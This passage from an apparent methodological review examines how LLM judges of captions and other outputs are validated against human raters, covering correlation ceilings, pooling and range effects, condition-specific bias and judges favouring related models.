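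Dividing the judge's correlation by the ceiling estimates how well the judge would correlate with $M$, the average rating from a very large panel. The table shows these estimates for a range of values.

| Correlation between the students | Ceiling for their average | Judge with a very large panel, sound | Judge with a very large panel, picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.816 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.866 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
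| 0.7 | 0.907 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.943 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.973 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

Nobody can tell which row applies without knowing how much the students agreed with each other. Sound and picture may also belong in different rows. If the students' agreement was 0.9 on sound but only 0.5 on picture, the judge would be better at scoring picture (0.90) than sound (0.84), the reverse of what the published correlations suggest.

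A correlation can exceed its ceiling only by chance, so the published values imply that the students' ratings should have correlated with each other at about 0.5 or more for sound and 0.37 or more for picture. This assumes that the published values are correlations with the students' average ratings. If they are instead averages of a separate coefficient for each student, the ceiling is $\sqrt{R_1}$ and the minimum for sound rises to 0.67.

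These formulas hold for Pearson correlations and are only approximate for Spearman's rho. They also assume that raters make independent errors of about the same size. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) relaxes the assumption of equal size by estimating the error separately for each item from the spread of its ratings. The square of the resulting ceiling should predict the correlation between two separate panels' ratings. Cumlin tested this on four datasets of speech, film and music ratings by splitting each dataset's raters into halves. For three datasets, the predictions were within 0.01 of the actual correlations (0.798 against 0.801, for example). For the fourth, the prediction was 0.258 and the actual correlation was 0.297.

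The ceiling can vary a lot within one dataset. Cumlin applied the method to a program that predicts how people rate the quality of speech recordings. The program's correlation was 0.873 over all recordings, with a ceiling of 0.954, but only 0.392 on recordings with bursts of distortion, with a ceiling of 0.701. Part of the program's poor result on the distorted recordings therefore came from the raters. Cumlin recommends at least three ratings per item for estimating the ceiling this way, and the Maryland captions have two.

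A judge can correlate poorly with human raters even when the raters agree with each other. The nine raters in Tiwari's study had an average correlation with each other of 0.967, and their pooled scores had a reliability of 0.996. That puts the ceiling on a judge's correlation at 0.998, so disagreement among the raters can't explain why the two judges reached only 0.258 and 0.303. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports the reliability of both a single reviewer and the pooled average next to the judge's correlations, so readers can make the same check.

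### Comparing the judge with agreement between people

Many researchers compare the judge's correlation with human raters to the raters' correlation with each other, without estimating the ceiling. If the two are similar, they conclude that the judge is about as good as a person. This comparison usually favors the judge, because the judge is correlated with the average of several raters, while each rater is correlated with only one other. An average contains less random error than a single rater's scores, so it is easier to predict.

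Under the assumptions above, an additional rater who is as consistent as the others would correlate with the panel's average at $\sqrt{R_1R_k}$. For example, if two raters correlate with each other at 0.5, a third would correlate with their average at 0.58. A judge that scored 0.58 against that average would therefore only be as good as a single rater, even though its score is higher than the 0.5 correlation between the two raters.

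*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) reports two limits and calls both ceilings. The first is a typical rater's correlation with the other raters' consensus, and the second is the square root of the panel's reliability. A very good judge's correlation can exceed the first but shouldn't exceed the second.

In *CineMME* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), an LLM judge seems to agree with human experts about as well as they agree with each other. The benchmark includes open-ended questions about short film clips, and the judge scores the answers from 0 to 10 against a reference answer. Two experts scored 110 of the answers with the same rubric. The judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.758 with the experts' average, and the experts' scores had a correlation of 0.775 with each other. The main text reports Pearson correlations, which are slightly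 higher for the judge (0.758) than between the experts (0.752).

Liu and colleagues warn in their appendix that the two figures use different reference scores and that they report the sizes only descriptively, but they also give figures that allow a fair comparison. The judge's Spearman correlation was 0.756 with one expert and 0.673 with the other, averaging 0.715, while the correlation between the experts was 0.775. The judge came within one point of the first expert on 63.6% of answers and of the second on 51.8%, while the experts came within one point of each other on 71.8%. The judge therefore seems somewhat worse than a third expert would be, although 110 answers are too few to be sure (the 95% interval for the 0.758 alone is 0.65 to 0.84).

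In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had people work with chatbots to make an image resembling a target, write a job application message and invent funny acronyms. The researchers had described the chatbots' abilities accurately, exaggerated them or played them down. GPT-5 scored the results, and three human raters scored 54 submissions for each task. The Spearman correlation between GPT-5's scores and the raters' average was 0.575 for images, 0.171 for messages and 0.156 for acronyms.

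*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports an even larger mismatch. Pairs of experts correlated at 0.158 on average, while the judge correlated at 0.715 with the average of 16 experts. Some pairs of experts correlated as highly as 0.88, so the researchers' conclusion that the judge matches the experts' collective opinion more consistently than any single expert matches another is wrong if taken literally.

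The table applies the formulas to all three studies. The third column is the fair benchmark for a judge meant to replace one rater.

| Material scored | Two raters with each other | One more rater with the average (estimated) | Judge with the average | Ceiling (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about film clips, 2 raters | 0.775 | 0.82 | 0.758 | 0.93 |
| Answers about management decisions, 16 raters | 0.158 | 0.34 | 0.715 | 0.87 |
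| Images resembling a target, 3 raters | 0.387 | 0.50 | 0.575 | 0.81 |
| Job application messages, 3 raters | 0.280 | 0.39 | 0.171 | 0.73 |
| Funny acronyms, 3 raters | 0.226 | 0.32 | 0.156 | 0.68 |

The management judge still looks much better than a single expert, but the benchmark it beats is about 0.34 and not 0.158.

Morabito and colleagues average the correlations across their three tasks, getting 0.301 for the judge and 0.298 for pairs of raters, and conclude that the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. But this average combines a good result on images with poor results on the other two tasks, where the judge's correlation was less than half of what another rater would probably have reached. They attribute the low values to the subjectivity of the tasks. Subjectivity can explain only part of the shortfall, because the estimated ceilings for messages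 and acronyms are still about 0.7. Chance could explain much of it, since each task had only 54 submissions.

Agreement among raters doesn't limit how well a judge can match their average. In the paper's own result for images, the judge's correlation with the raters was 0.575, while the raters' correlation with each other was 0.387. The paper still calls human agreement the "practical ceiling" for a judge, on the grounds that a judge can't be expected to agree with raters more than they agree among themselves.

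He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, avoided the mismatch by giving people the same task as the judge. They held out each rater in turn and measured how well that person's scores matched the median of the others. They used published data on LLM judges of code summaries, commit messages and code readability. The best judge from each original study agreed less with the human median than a held-out person did. Three newer models and two systems that combine several LLM agents were not consistently better.

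This method needs at least three raters, because holding out one of two leaves only one person for comparison. The Maryland study had two student raters, so it could compare only individual scores, the judge's with each student's and the two students' with each other.

### Captions on which the raters disagree

An overall correlation also mixes captions that all raters score alike with captions they disagree on. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should separate the two, because disagreement among people can make a judge look better than it is.

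In MNLI, one of the datasets Elangovan and colleagues used, five people labelled each pair of sentences by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers also had the model Claude 3 Sonnet label the pairs, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha.

| Items | Share of items | People with each other | Judge with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
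| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

When all five raters agree, the judge makes errors that none of them made, and it seems to outperform people only where they disagree. Overall, it seems as good as a person, but Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy labels create the impression that a judge matches the human majority.

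A simulation shows that even a judge that answers at random can benefit from disagreement among raters. When two people disagree about an item, a third label either matches one of them, which is more agreement than they had with each other, or matches neither, which is no worse. In a dataset with enough disputed items, random labels can therefore appear to agree with people better than people agree with each other.

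The comparison in the table is somewhat unfair to both the judge and the people. The people score 1.00 in the second row only because the researchers selected items on which those five people agreed. A sixth person would probably have disagreed with them occasionally. For the last row, the researchers selected items on which the five disagreed, which guarantees the people a low score but doesn't affect the judge.

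He and colleagues tested how much this selection matters by putting a person in the judge's place. For the code summaries, they held out one of the three raters and called a summary disputed if the other two disagreed. When rating how well disputed summaries covered the code, the held-out rater appeared to outperform the others, just as GPT-4-turbo had. So an apparent advantage on disputed items is not evidence that a judge is better than people. The judge's errors on unanimous items are still informative, because the right answer is hardly in doubt when all the raters agree.

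Selvakumar and colleagues could split their 200 captions in the same way, into those the students scored similarly and those they scored very differently. Averages are particularly misleading in the second group. If one student gives a caption 0.2 because they consider the invented sounds a serious error, and the other gives it 0.8 because the main sound is right, the average is 0.5. A judge that also gives 0.5 appears exactly right, although neither student thought the caption deserved that score.

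Raters sometimes disagree on an item for which more than one rating is defensible. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study such items in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. They distinguish between a forced choice, where the rater has to pick one option, and a response set, where the rater marks every option that seems reasonable.

A forced choice can make two raters who understand an item the same way appear to disagree. Suppose a person and an LLM both consider a comment borderline, so that "toxic" and "not toxic" are both reasonable. If the person picks "not toxic" in such cases and the LLM picks "toxic", each case counts as an error by the LLM. Another LLM could make the same choices as the person in borderline cases, misjudge some of the clear ones, and still score higher.

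Guerdan and colleagues tested the consequences with five commercial LLMs that rated the toxicity of online comments. The judge they selected by ordinary validation performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for a comment to have several reasonable ratings. They present this as an extreme case, and toxicity is more open to interpretation than whether a caption mentions a barking dog.

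Caption scores between 0 and 1 can still reasonably differ, as in the example of the crying baby and the laughing man. The Maryland researchers could have asked each student for the lowest and highest acceptable score, then counted how often the judge's score fell within that range. This would have separated differences in scoring convention from mistakes.

### Consistent raters who measure something else

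High reliability shows that raters agree with each other, but they may agree about something other than what the researchers want to measure. Narayanan (2026) found an extreme example in SummEval, described in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*. SummEval contains 1,600 summaries, produced by 16 systems that each summarized the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance, and the dataset keeps the two panels' ratings separate.

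Narayanan had Qwen2.5 models of six sizes rate the same summaries and computed the Pearson correlation between each model's ratings and each panel's average ratings. The table shows the results for the largest model, with 32 billion parameters.

| Quality | Judge with experts | Judge with crowdworkers | Experts with crowdworkers | Reliability of expert average | Reliability of crowd average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
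| Coherence | 0.568 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Consistency | 0.605 | 0.025 | 0.006 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Fluency | 0.433 | 0.028 | 0.052 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Relevance | 0.594 | 0.073 | 0.072 | 0.71 | 0.82 |

The judge's scores agree moderately with human ratings or not at all, depending on the panel. A researcher who had only the crowdworkers' ratings would conclude that the judge was useless. Correcting for random error would barely change the judge's correlation of 0.030 with those ratings, because their ceiling is about 0.91 and 0.030 divided by 0.91 is still about 0.03.

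The judge's average correlation with the experts rose from 0.133 for the smallest model to 0.550 for the largest, while its correlation with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.019 and 0.053. The experts' own average predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did, so the judge's ability doesn't explain why it correlated less with the crowdworkers.

One crowdworker's ratings correlated with the average of the other four at 0.61 to 0.63, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random either. That is almost exactly the correlation that the formula for an additional rater predicts from their reliability. But their ratings didn't distinguish between the systems that wrote the summaries. The choice of system accounted for 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' average ratings and about 1% in the crowd's, which is what chance alone would produce. Narayanan recommends checking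 this share whenever a benchmark is meant to compare systems, since it reveals a problem that reliability doesn't.

It is less clear what the crowdworkers were responding to. The source article accounted for only 11% to 16% of the variance in their ratings, and chance would give about 6%, although Narayanan writes that the ratings varied mainly with the article. The ratings had a reliability above 0.8, so most of what the crowdworkers agreed on must have been specific to individual summaries. If crowd ratings had been attached to the wrong summary of the right article, the pattern would be much the same, and Narayanan's checks of the data, which reproduce the published agreement within the panels, wouldn't detect the error. There is no direct evidence of such a mix-up, but it would be worth ruling out.

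Narayanan cautions that the result comes from one dataset, one family of models and one style of prompt, and that it doesn't establish which panel was right. The panels also followed different procedures. The crowdworkers rated once and anonymously, while the experts rated twice and could see each other's first scores before the second round. SummEval reports that the experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between the rounds, so some of their high reliability comes from seeing each other's scores. Narayanan examined 12 other datasets and found none that would allow the same test on individual items.

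A milder version of this split appears in *GPT-4 as an Effective Zero-Shot Evaluator for Scientific Figure Captions* (2023), in which PhD students and undergraduates rated captions for figures from scientific papers.

*GPT-4 as an Effective Zero-Shot Evaluator for Scientific Figure Captions* reports a Kendall's tau of 0.401 between GPT-4's scores and the PhD students' ratings, roughly equivalent to a Spearman's rho of 0.57. GPT-4's scores agreed with the PhD students' ratings more closely than the undergraduates' ratings did.

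*Five Years of SCICAP* (Huang, Rossi and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective on the project behind that study, attributes the difference to what each group wanted from a caption. The undergraduates cared more about a clear message, while the PhD students cared more about exact numbers and technical detail. Both preferences are reasonable, so whether GPT-4 is a good judge of these captions depends partly on who will read them.

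### What two graduate students can stand for

Raters are unlikely to split as widely over the Maryland captions as the SummEval raters did. Whether a caption mentions typing is much less a matter of opinion than whether a summary is coherent, and raters who see the same reference should mostly notice the same errors.

Raters may still weigh the same errors differently. A deaf viewer who relies on captions might consider an invented siren far worse than a missing one, and a sound engineer might deduct more for confusing an engine starting with one revving. The Maryland students were introduced to the judge's rubric, so their scores probably reflect the weight the rubric gives each error. That makes them suitable for testing whether Qwen3-32B applies the rubric as intended, but less suitable for representing people in general, as the paper implies they do when it calls their scores "human judgment".

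Two raters are also too few to show how much the result depends on who does the rating. In *CineMME*, the judge's correlations with the two experts differed by 0.08, although both experts used the same rubric. Choosing two other students could have changed the Maryland correlations by a similar amount. Resampling the captions wouldn't show this variation, because every resample would use ratings from the same two people.

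The students may have known what the researchers hoped to find. Morabito and colleagues recruited raters from their own lab and say the raters knew the project's general aims, but not which model or condition each submission came from. Selvakumar and colleagues don't say how they recruited the students or what they told them. Hiding the condition would have been difficult anyway, because the students had both references. If the picture reference describes a dog chasing a chicken and the sound reference describes someone typing, the clip is obviously counterfactual. A student who expected models to invent sounds from the picture might then have scored the caption more harshly. The judge's sound scores were less open to this bias, because it scored sound without the picture reference.

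More raters of the same kind would solve only some of these problems. If single raters correlate at 0.5, going from two to five raises the ceiling from 0.816 to 0.913 and makes the average less dependent on any one person. But five graduate students introduced to the rubric in the same way would still share its conventions. Finding out whether the judge agrees with anyone else would require ratings of at least some of the 200 captions from people outside that group, such as deaf viewers or people who work with sound.

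## Why agreement on captions does not validate a comparison between conditions or models

Most studies average the scores of many captions to conclude that one model describes sound better than another, or that captions get worse under some condition. The Maryland study compares factual with counterfactual clips in this way. Such a comparison is right only if the judge makes the same average error on both groups. The judge's correlation with human raters doesn't show whether it does, and that correlation also depends partly on which captions the researchers combined.

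### How pooling raises a correlation

Selvakumar and colleagues computed their correlations over 100 captions for factual clips and 100 for counterfactual ones together. Suppose that people and the judge both gave the factual captions an average of 0.60 for sound and the counterfactual ones 0.23, the averages reported for Qwen2.5-Omni. Suppose also that both sets of scores had a standard deviation of 0.25 within each group. If $r_w$ is the correlation within each group, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $\Delta$ the difference between the two averages, the Pearson correlation over all 200 captions is

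$$r_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{r_w\sigma^2 + \Delta^2/4}{\sigma^2 + \Delta^2/4}$$

The term $\Delta^2/4$ is the variance from the difference between the groups, which the human and judge scores share completely. With these numbers, a correlation of 0.70 within each group becomes 0.81 when the groups are pooled. Even if the judge's scores were unrelated to the human scores within each group, the pooled correlation would be 0.35.

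The assumed standard deviation matters because a gap of 0.37 stands out less when scores vary more. The last column of the table is calculated backwards from the published value for sound, with rho treated as a Pearson correlation.

| Standard deviation within each group | Pooled value if the groups have 0.70 | Pooled value if the groups have 0 | Value within groups if the pooled one is 0.816 |
|---|---|---|---|
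| 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.76 |

A judge should give lower scores to captions that miss the soundtrack, so it is reasonable for the pooled correlation to include this ability. But a caption about a barking dog is easy to tell from a reference about typing, so the pooled correlation overstates how well the judge does the harder task of ranking captions for the same kind of clip.

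Pooling may also explain part of the gap between the Maryland correlations for sound (0.816) and picture (0.732). Swapping the soundtrack lowers the sound scores but changes neither the picture nor its reference, so the picture scores should have about the same average on both kinds of clip. In support of this, the model's descriptions of the picture got no worse when the study blocked the route from sound to output on counterfactual clips, which suggests that the unrelated sound had not been interfering. If so, pooling raised only the correlation for sound. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the judge's correlation within each kind of clip would be about 0.72 for sound, slightly lower than for picture.

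This is only a hypothesis. The captions in the human study may have had different averages from Qwen2.5-Omni's. Chance or less consistent human ratings of the picture could also have produced the gap. Computing rho separately for each group of 100 could test the hypothesis.

*CHARTANNO* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which models add explanatory text and markings to charts, reports its validation in this way. It compares GPT-5.4's scores for 600 annotated charts with the average ratings of three visualisation researchers. The table gives Spearman's rho for the overall score and for semantic consistency, which is whether the annotations convey the intended meaning clearly.

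| Model that annotated the charts | Charts | Semantic consistency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 300 | 0.743 | 0.794 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 150 | 0.798 | 0.821 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 150 | 0.803 | 0.868 |
| All three | 600 | 0.819 | 0.859 |

For semantic consistency, the pooled Spearman correlation of 0.819 is higher than the correlation for any single model. Someone who knew only the pooled value would overestimate how well GPT-5.4 ranks Gemini's charts, which probably matter most to anyone choosing among strong models.

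### How a narrow range of quality lowers a correlation

Within a single group, the correlation can also be misleadingly low. Suppose the scores of a judge and a human rater correlate at 0.80 on a varied set of captions, and both then score a set where the standard deviation of caption quality is half as large. With errors of the same size as before, the correlation would fall to 0.50 because the captions are harder to tell apart.

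In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) uses this effect to explain an uneven validation result. Xu made language models explain concepts by analogy, either by asking for an analogy (prompting) or by adding a vector to the model's internal activations while it wrote (steering). The judge, Qwen-2.5-72B, rated the quality of the analogies from 1 to 5. Fifteen people used the same rubric to rate explanations of 30 concepts under three conditions (literal, steered and prompted), without knowing which condition each explanation came from.

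Over all 90 explanations, rho between the judge's scores and the average human ratings was 0.663. By model, rho was 0.807 for Qwen-2.5-14B, 0.604 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.502 for Llama-3.1-8B. Xu says Llama's rho was low because steering had little effect on the model, which left its explanations more alike.

The judge's scores partly support this. On the full test set, the difference in average analogy quality between prompted and literal explanations was 0.79 points for Llama, 1.58 for Qwen and 1.64 for Gemma. Gemma's difference was about as large as Qwen's, but its correlation was much closer to Llama's, so range alone can't explain the differences in correlation. Chance could explain them, since there were only 30 explanations per model. Even the difference between 0.807 and 0.502 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

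The overall correlation of 0.663 also combines three conditions with very different average ratings. People gave the literal explanations 1.32 on average, the steered ones 3.16 and the prompted ones 3.80. If people had rated every literal explanation below all the others, a judge that gave one score to the literal explanations and a higher score to the rest would reach a rho of 0.82. The overall correlation is therefore weak evidence that Xu's judge can distinguish a good analogy from a mediocre one.

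A wider range of scores may also explain why GPT-5.4's scores agreed best with people's on the charts of the weakest model in *CHARTANNO*. Qwen3.5-9B's code failed to produce a chart in 14% to 24% of cases, depending on the instructions, and the scoring rules give a failed chart 0. If the 600 charts included such failures, people and the judge would have easily agreed on them.

The same problem would affect separate Maryland correlations. Many captions for counterfactual clips miss the soundtrack entirely and should score close to 0, so a low rho for that group could mean that the judge is inaccurate or that the captions differed too little in quality to rank well.

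### A judge that is harsher in one condition

A bias that is the same in both conditions cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other, but a bias in only one condition changes the difference by its full amount. Suppose people would rate factual captions 0.60 for sound on average and counterfactual ones 0.33, a difference of 0.27. The judge gives the factual captions the same average as people do but may be too lenient or too harsh on the counterfactual ones. As before, the correlation within each group is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.25.

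| Judge's average on counterfactual captions | Difference measured by the judge | Pooled correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 (too lenient) | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 0.33 (correct) | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| 0.23 (too harsh) | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 0.13 (much too harsh) | 0.47 | 0.77 |

The measured difference almost triples from the first row to the last, while the correlation stays between 0.74 and 0.78. The correlation is slightly higher for a judge that is too harsh than for one that is correct, because the bias widens a gap between the two groups that people also see. A sample of 200 captions is too small to reliably tell these correlations apart.

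Xu's study seems to contain a large bias of this kind. The averages below are for analogy quality. The judge's and the humans' averages cover the same three models, but the judge's come from 300 test concepts and the humans' from 30, so small differences mean little.

| Condition | People | Judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 1.32 | 2.73 | +1.41 |
| Steered | 3.16 | 3.34 | +0.18 |
| Prompted | 3.80 | 4.07 | +0.27 |

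The judge scored the literal explanations far too high. Its rubric reserves a score of 1 for explanations without an analogy, and most of these presumably had none. The judge rated fluency and relevance in the same answer, and high scores on those may have raised its score for analogy quality. As a result, steering improved analogy quality by 0.61 points according to the judge and by 1.84 according to people. Xu correctly notes that people put the three conditions in the same order as the judge, but the judge understated the main effect by a factor of three. Neither the overall rho nor the three separate ones would have shown this.

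The Maryland judge could be harsher on one kind of clip because captions for the two kinds contain different faults. A typical counterfactual caption invents a sound and misses the real one. A typical factual caption gets some sounds right and leaves out others, such as the man's laughter in the clip of the dog and the chicken. A judge that deducts too little for omissions will raise the factual average more than the counterfactual average, because a caption that gets nothing right has no marks to lose.

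Judges can differ widely in how well they notice different faults. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, had seven LLM judges choose between a correct answer and one with a single planted flaw, such as a fabricated fact or a missing important qualification. The table shows how often four of the judges chose correctly on 139 deliberately difficult pairs.

| Judge | All pairs | Fabricated facts | Omissions |
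|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.3% | 80.8% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.2% | 66.7% | 38.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.3% | 56.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 26.9% | 51.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that overall accuracy doesn't predict sensitivity to omissions, since the two judges that did best on omissions, Llama and GPT-4o-mini, were among the three worst overall. But there were only 30 omission pairs, and none of the seven judges had a confidence interval entirely above the 50% expected from guessing, so these two may not have detected the omissions at all. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more informative. It was the best judge overall and detected most of the fabricated facts, yet it usually preferred the answer with something missing.

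The Maryland judge has an easier task, because its reference lists the sounds that a caption should mention, and a missing siren is much more obvious than a missing qualification in a legal answer. But a judge can do well overall and still be unreliable on one kind of fault, which can distort a comparison between conditions whenever their faults differ.

### Judges that favour related models

Comparisons between models have an additional source of bias, because a judge may prefer text written by itself or by related models. It isn't enough to show that a judge gives its own answers high scores, since they may really be better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate the two explanations with a regression. Leaving out a constant for each quality being rated, their model is

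$$\tilde S = a_j + b_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda_j\,[\text{same family}] + \text{error}$$

$\tilde S$ is the score from judge $j$, and $S$ is the average human score for the same answer. $a_j$ and $b_j$ account for the judge being more lenient than people or using the scale differently. Each bracket equals 1 if the description inside it applies and 0 otherwise. So $\gamma_j$ is the bonus a judge gives its own answers over equally good answers by unrelated models, and $\lambda_j$ is the bonus it gives answers by other models in its family.

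The researchers collected answers from nine models to 596 prompts. Three people rated each answer on qualities such as completeness and factual correctness, and the same nine models acted as judges. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their families. The Llama and Mistral judges showed no family bias, and Llama 3 8B was harsher on its own answers. The biases were small, around 0.02 for the best models on a scale up to 1, but the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the same size.

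Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that noise in the human ratings could inflate these estimates. If a judge's own answers really are better and the human scores only partly reflect this, the regression will count the rest of the difference as favouritism. The human raters had low chance-corrected agreement (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28), but the main results stayed similar when the researchers replaced the human scores with averages from judges in other model families.

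In the Maryland study, the judge (Qwen3-32B) and the main model under test (Qwen2.5-Omni) both belong to the Qwen family. *Play Favorites* didn't include a Qwen judge, and the results for other families are mixed, so it's hard to guess whether Qwen3-32B scores captions from other Qwen models too high. Even if it does, the main result is fairly safe, because Qwen2.5-Omni wrote both the factual and the counterfactual captions. If the judge raised both sets of scores by the same amount, the difference between them wouldn't change.

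A comparison with other models would be less safe. On counterfactual clips, Qwen2.5-Omni's captions scored 23% for sound and MiniCPM-o's scored 22.1%, so a bonus of 0.02 would be enough to reverse their order. The paper draws no conclusion from this difference, which is too small to support one.

A judge can also favour weak models that it is not related to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges inflated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model will mark the wrong answer as correct. Those judges had no answer key, so the Maryland judge should be less prone to this. The paper's advice to calibrate a judge against known answers separately for each model it scores also applies to judges that have a key.

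Separate correlations for each model don't show that the judge is calibrated the same way across models. In *GENIUS* (2026), a benchmark for models that generate images, the judge's Pearson correlation with human experts was 0.963 for one model and 0.966 for another. Both correlations could be just as high if the judge scored one model more generously. The size of the judge's errors is better evidence, and *GENIUS* describes those errors as small relative to its scale of 0 to 2.

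Chen and colleagues tested the ranking more directly, since GPT-5.4 was both their judge and one of the models they were comparing. They had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview score 1,500 charts made by five models, including the judges themselves. Leaving out GPT-5.4's scores didn't change the order of the five models, so its preferences are unlikely to have decided the ranking, although the other two judges could share some of its biases.

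### Rankings of models can be reliable when single scores are not

Researchers distinguish item-level agreement, computed over single captions, from system-level agreement, computed over each model's average score. System-level agreement is usually higher because random errors average out. If a judge's score for one caption is typically off by 0.25 in a random direction, its average over 250 captions will be off by about 0.016.

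*MMAC* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports almost perfect system-level agreement for captions of sound. The benchmark checks whether a caption mentions a particular kind of information, such as a speaker's accent or a change in the background noise, and whether it gets this right. Four LLM judges and a team of three human annotators scored eight models' captions for a tenth of the 5,638 clips, giving five rankings of the models, one from each judge and one from the annotators. Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical, was 0.981, equivalent to an average Spearman correlation of 0.976 between any two of the rankings.

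The judges agreed on the order of the models even though they used the scale differently and gave the models different average scores. The eight models' accuracies on the full benchmark also ranged widely, from 22% to 47%, so a moderate bias towards one model would rarely have changed its rank.

The human ranking wasn't independent, however, because the annotators started from the judgments of Qwen3.6-27B, one of the four judges, and may have been reluctant to change them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and warn readers not to treat that judge's close match with the human ranking as a sign that it is better than the others. The agreement among the four LLM judges doesn't have this problem, but they could all be wrong in the same way.

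*MMAC* is good evidence that a judge with an imperfect scale can rank clearly different models. It is less helpful for the Maryland study, which compares two conditions. With only two averages to rank, a judge that got the order right by luck would show perfect system-level agreement. *MMAC*'s judges also gave different average scores, so agreement on a ranking doesn't establish the size of a gap.

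Random errors hardly affect an average over 250 captions per condition. A judge with a rho of only 0.4 could measure the Maryland difference accurately if its average error were the same in both conditions. If the average error differed, even a judge with a rho of 0.9 could get the difference wrong. To account for the whole difference between 60% and 23%, the judge would have to be 0.37 harsher, on average, on counterfactual captions than on factual ones. The printed examples make that very unlikely, since a caption about a barking dog deserves 0 when the soundtrack is typing. The direction of the main result is therefore safe, although the correlation doesn't prove it.

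Some of the study's other conclusions depend on much smaller differences. When the authors blocked the route from sound to output on factual clips, the scores for sound fell by only about 10%, so they infer that the model was mostly guessing the sounds from the picture. But the judge may give marks for describing things that look noisy, as the baby example in its prompt encourages. That would especially help captions written without access to the sound. The true fall could then be larger than 10%, and the model could be using the sound more than the authors think.

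### Using the judge on words decoded from inside the model

A validation result applies to the kind of text the raters scored, and a judge may do much worse on other text. Li and colleagues tested their judges on an existing set of answer pairs and on a version altered to mislead judges. Accuracy, averaged over three measures, was 47 points lower on the altered version for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 11 points lower for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

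The Maryland judge also scored words decoded from inside Qwen2.5-Omni, which the human study, as described, didn't include. A language model normally produces its next word by converting its final internal state into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The researchers applied the same conversion at each layer to the states at the positions that represent sound, and kept the highest-scoring word at each position. The results included words such as "drill", "horse" and "keyboard", some of them in Chinese.

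The judge gave these words 61.4%, compared with 23% for the captions on counterfactual clips. The students had rated ordinary captions in full sentences, so their agreement with the judge doesn't show how well it can interpret a list of words in two languages, where "horse" might mean neighing, hooves or no particular sound.

The two percentages also follow different scoring rules. Selvakumar and colleagues describe the score for decoded words as recall, the share of the real sounds that appear. Under the prompt for captions, invented sounds also lower the score. If the soundtrack is typing and the decoded words are "keyboard", "dog", "door" and "engine", recall is perfect because the one real sound is there. A caption that reported the same four sounds would lose marks for the three invented ones.

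Some of the difference between 61.4% and 23% must therefore come from the change of rule, unless the captions never contained a correct sound alongside an invented one. Chance matches may also add to the difference, since every position yields a decoded word and a long list is likely to contain something relevant. Scoring each clip's decoded words against the reference for a different clip could show how much chance matches contribute. The captions could also be scored for recall alone.

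It is also unclear whether the 61.4% covers only counterfactual clips or all 500. If it covers all 500, it should be compared with the average caption score on both kinds of clip, about 41.5%, which shrinks the gap from 38 points to 20. The figures for the other two models are explicitly for counterfactual clips, and the gaps are large, at 53 points for MiniCPM-o and 26 for VideoLLaMA. The objections about scoring rules and chance matches also apply to these two gaps.

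The study has better evidence that the models register sounds they don't report. Blocking the route from the picture in the final layers improved the captions themselves. In the clip with the typing soundtrack, VideoLLaMA stopped describing a barking dog and described someone typing on a keyboard, which it could hardly have done without registering the sound. The human study doesn't mention captions produced this way either, but they are ordinary sentences that the judge can compare with the reference as usual.

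## Checks that supply what the correlation lacks

A few easy checks could settle most of the doubts about the Maryland judge. The easiest needs no human raters, because the researcher writes captions whose scores should be obvious.

### Captions with a known answer

*MECAT* (Niu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on the LLM judge for its benchmark of detailed sound descriptions. The judge compared each caption with a reference and scored it from 0 to 10. Its prompt described each band of scores but gave no scored examples. The researchers gave the judge three sets of captions: accurate rewordings of the reference; generic captions, such as "A man is speaking" for every recording that contained only speech; and wrong captions, which were references for other recordings, picked at random.

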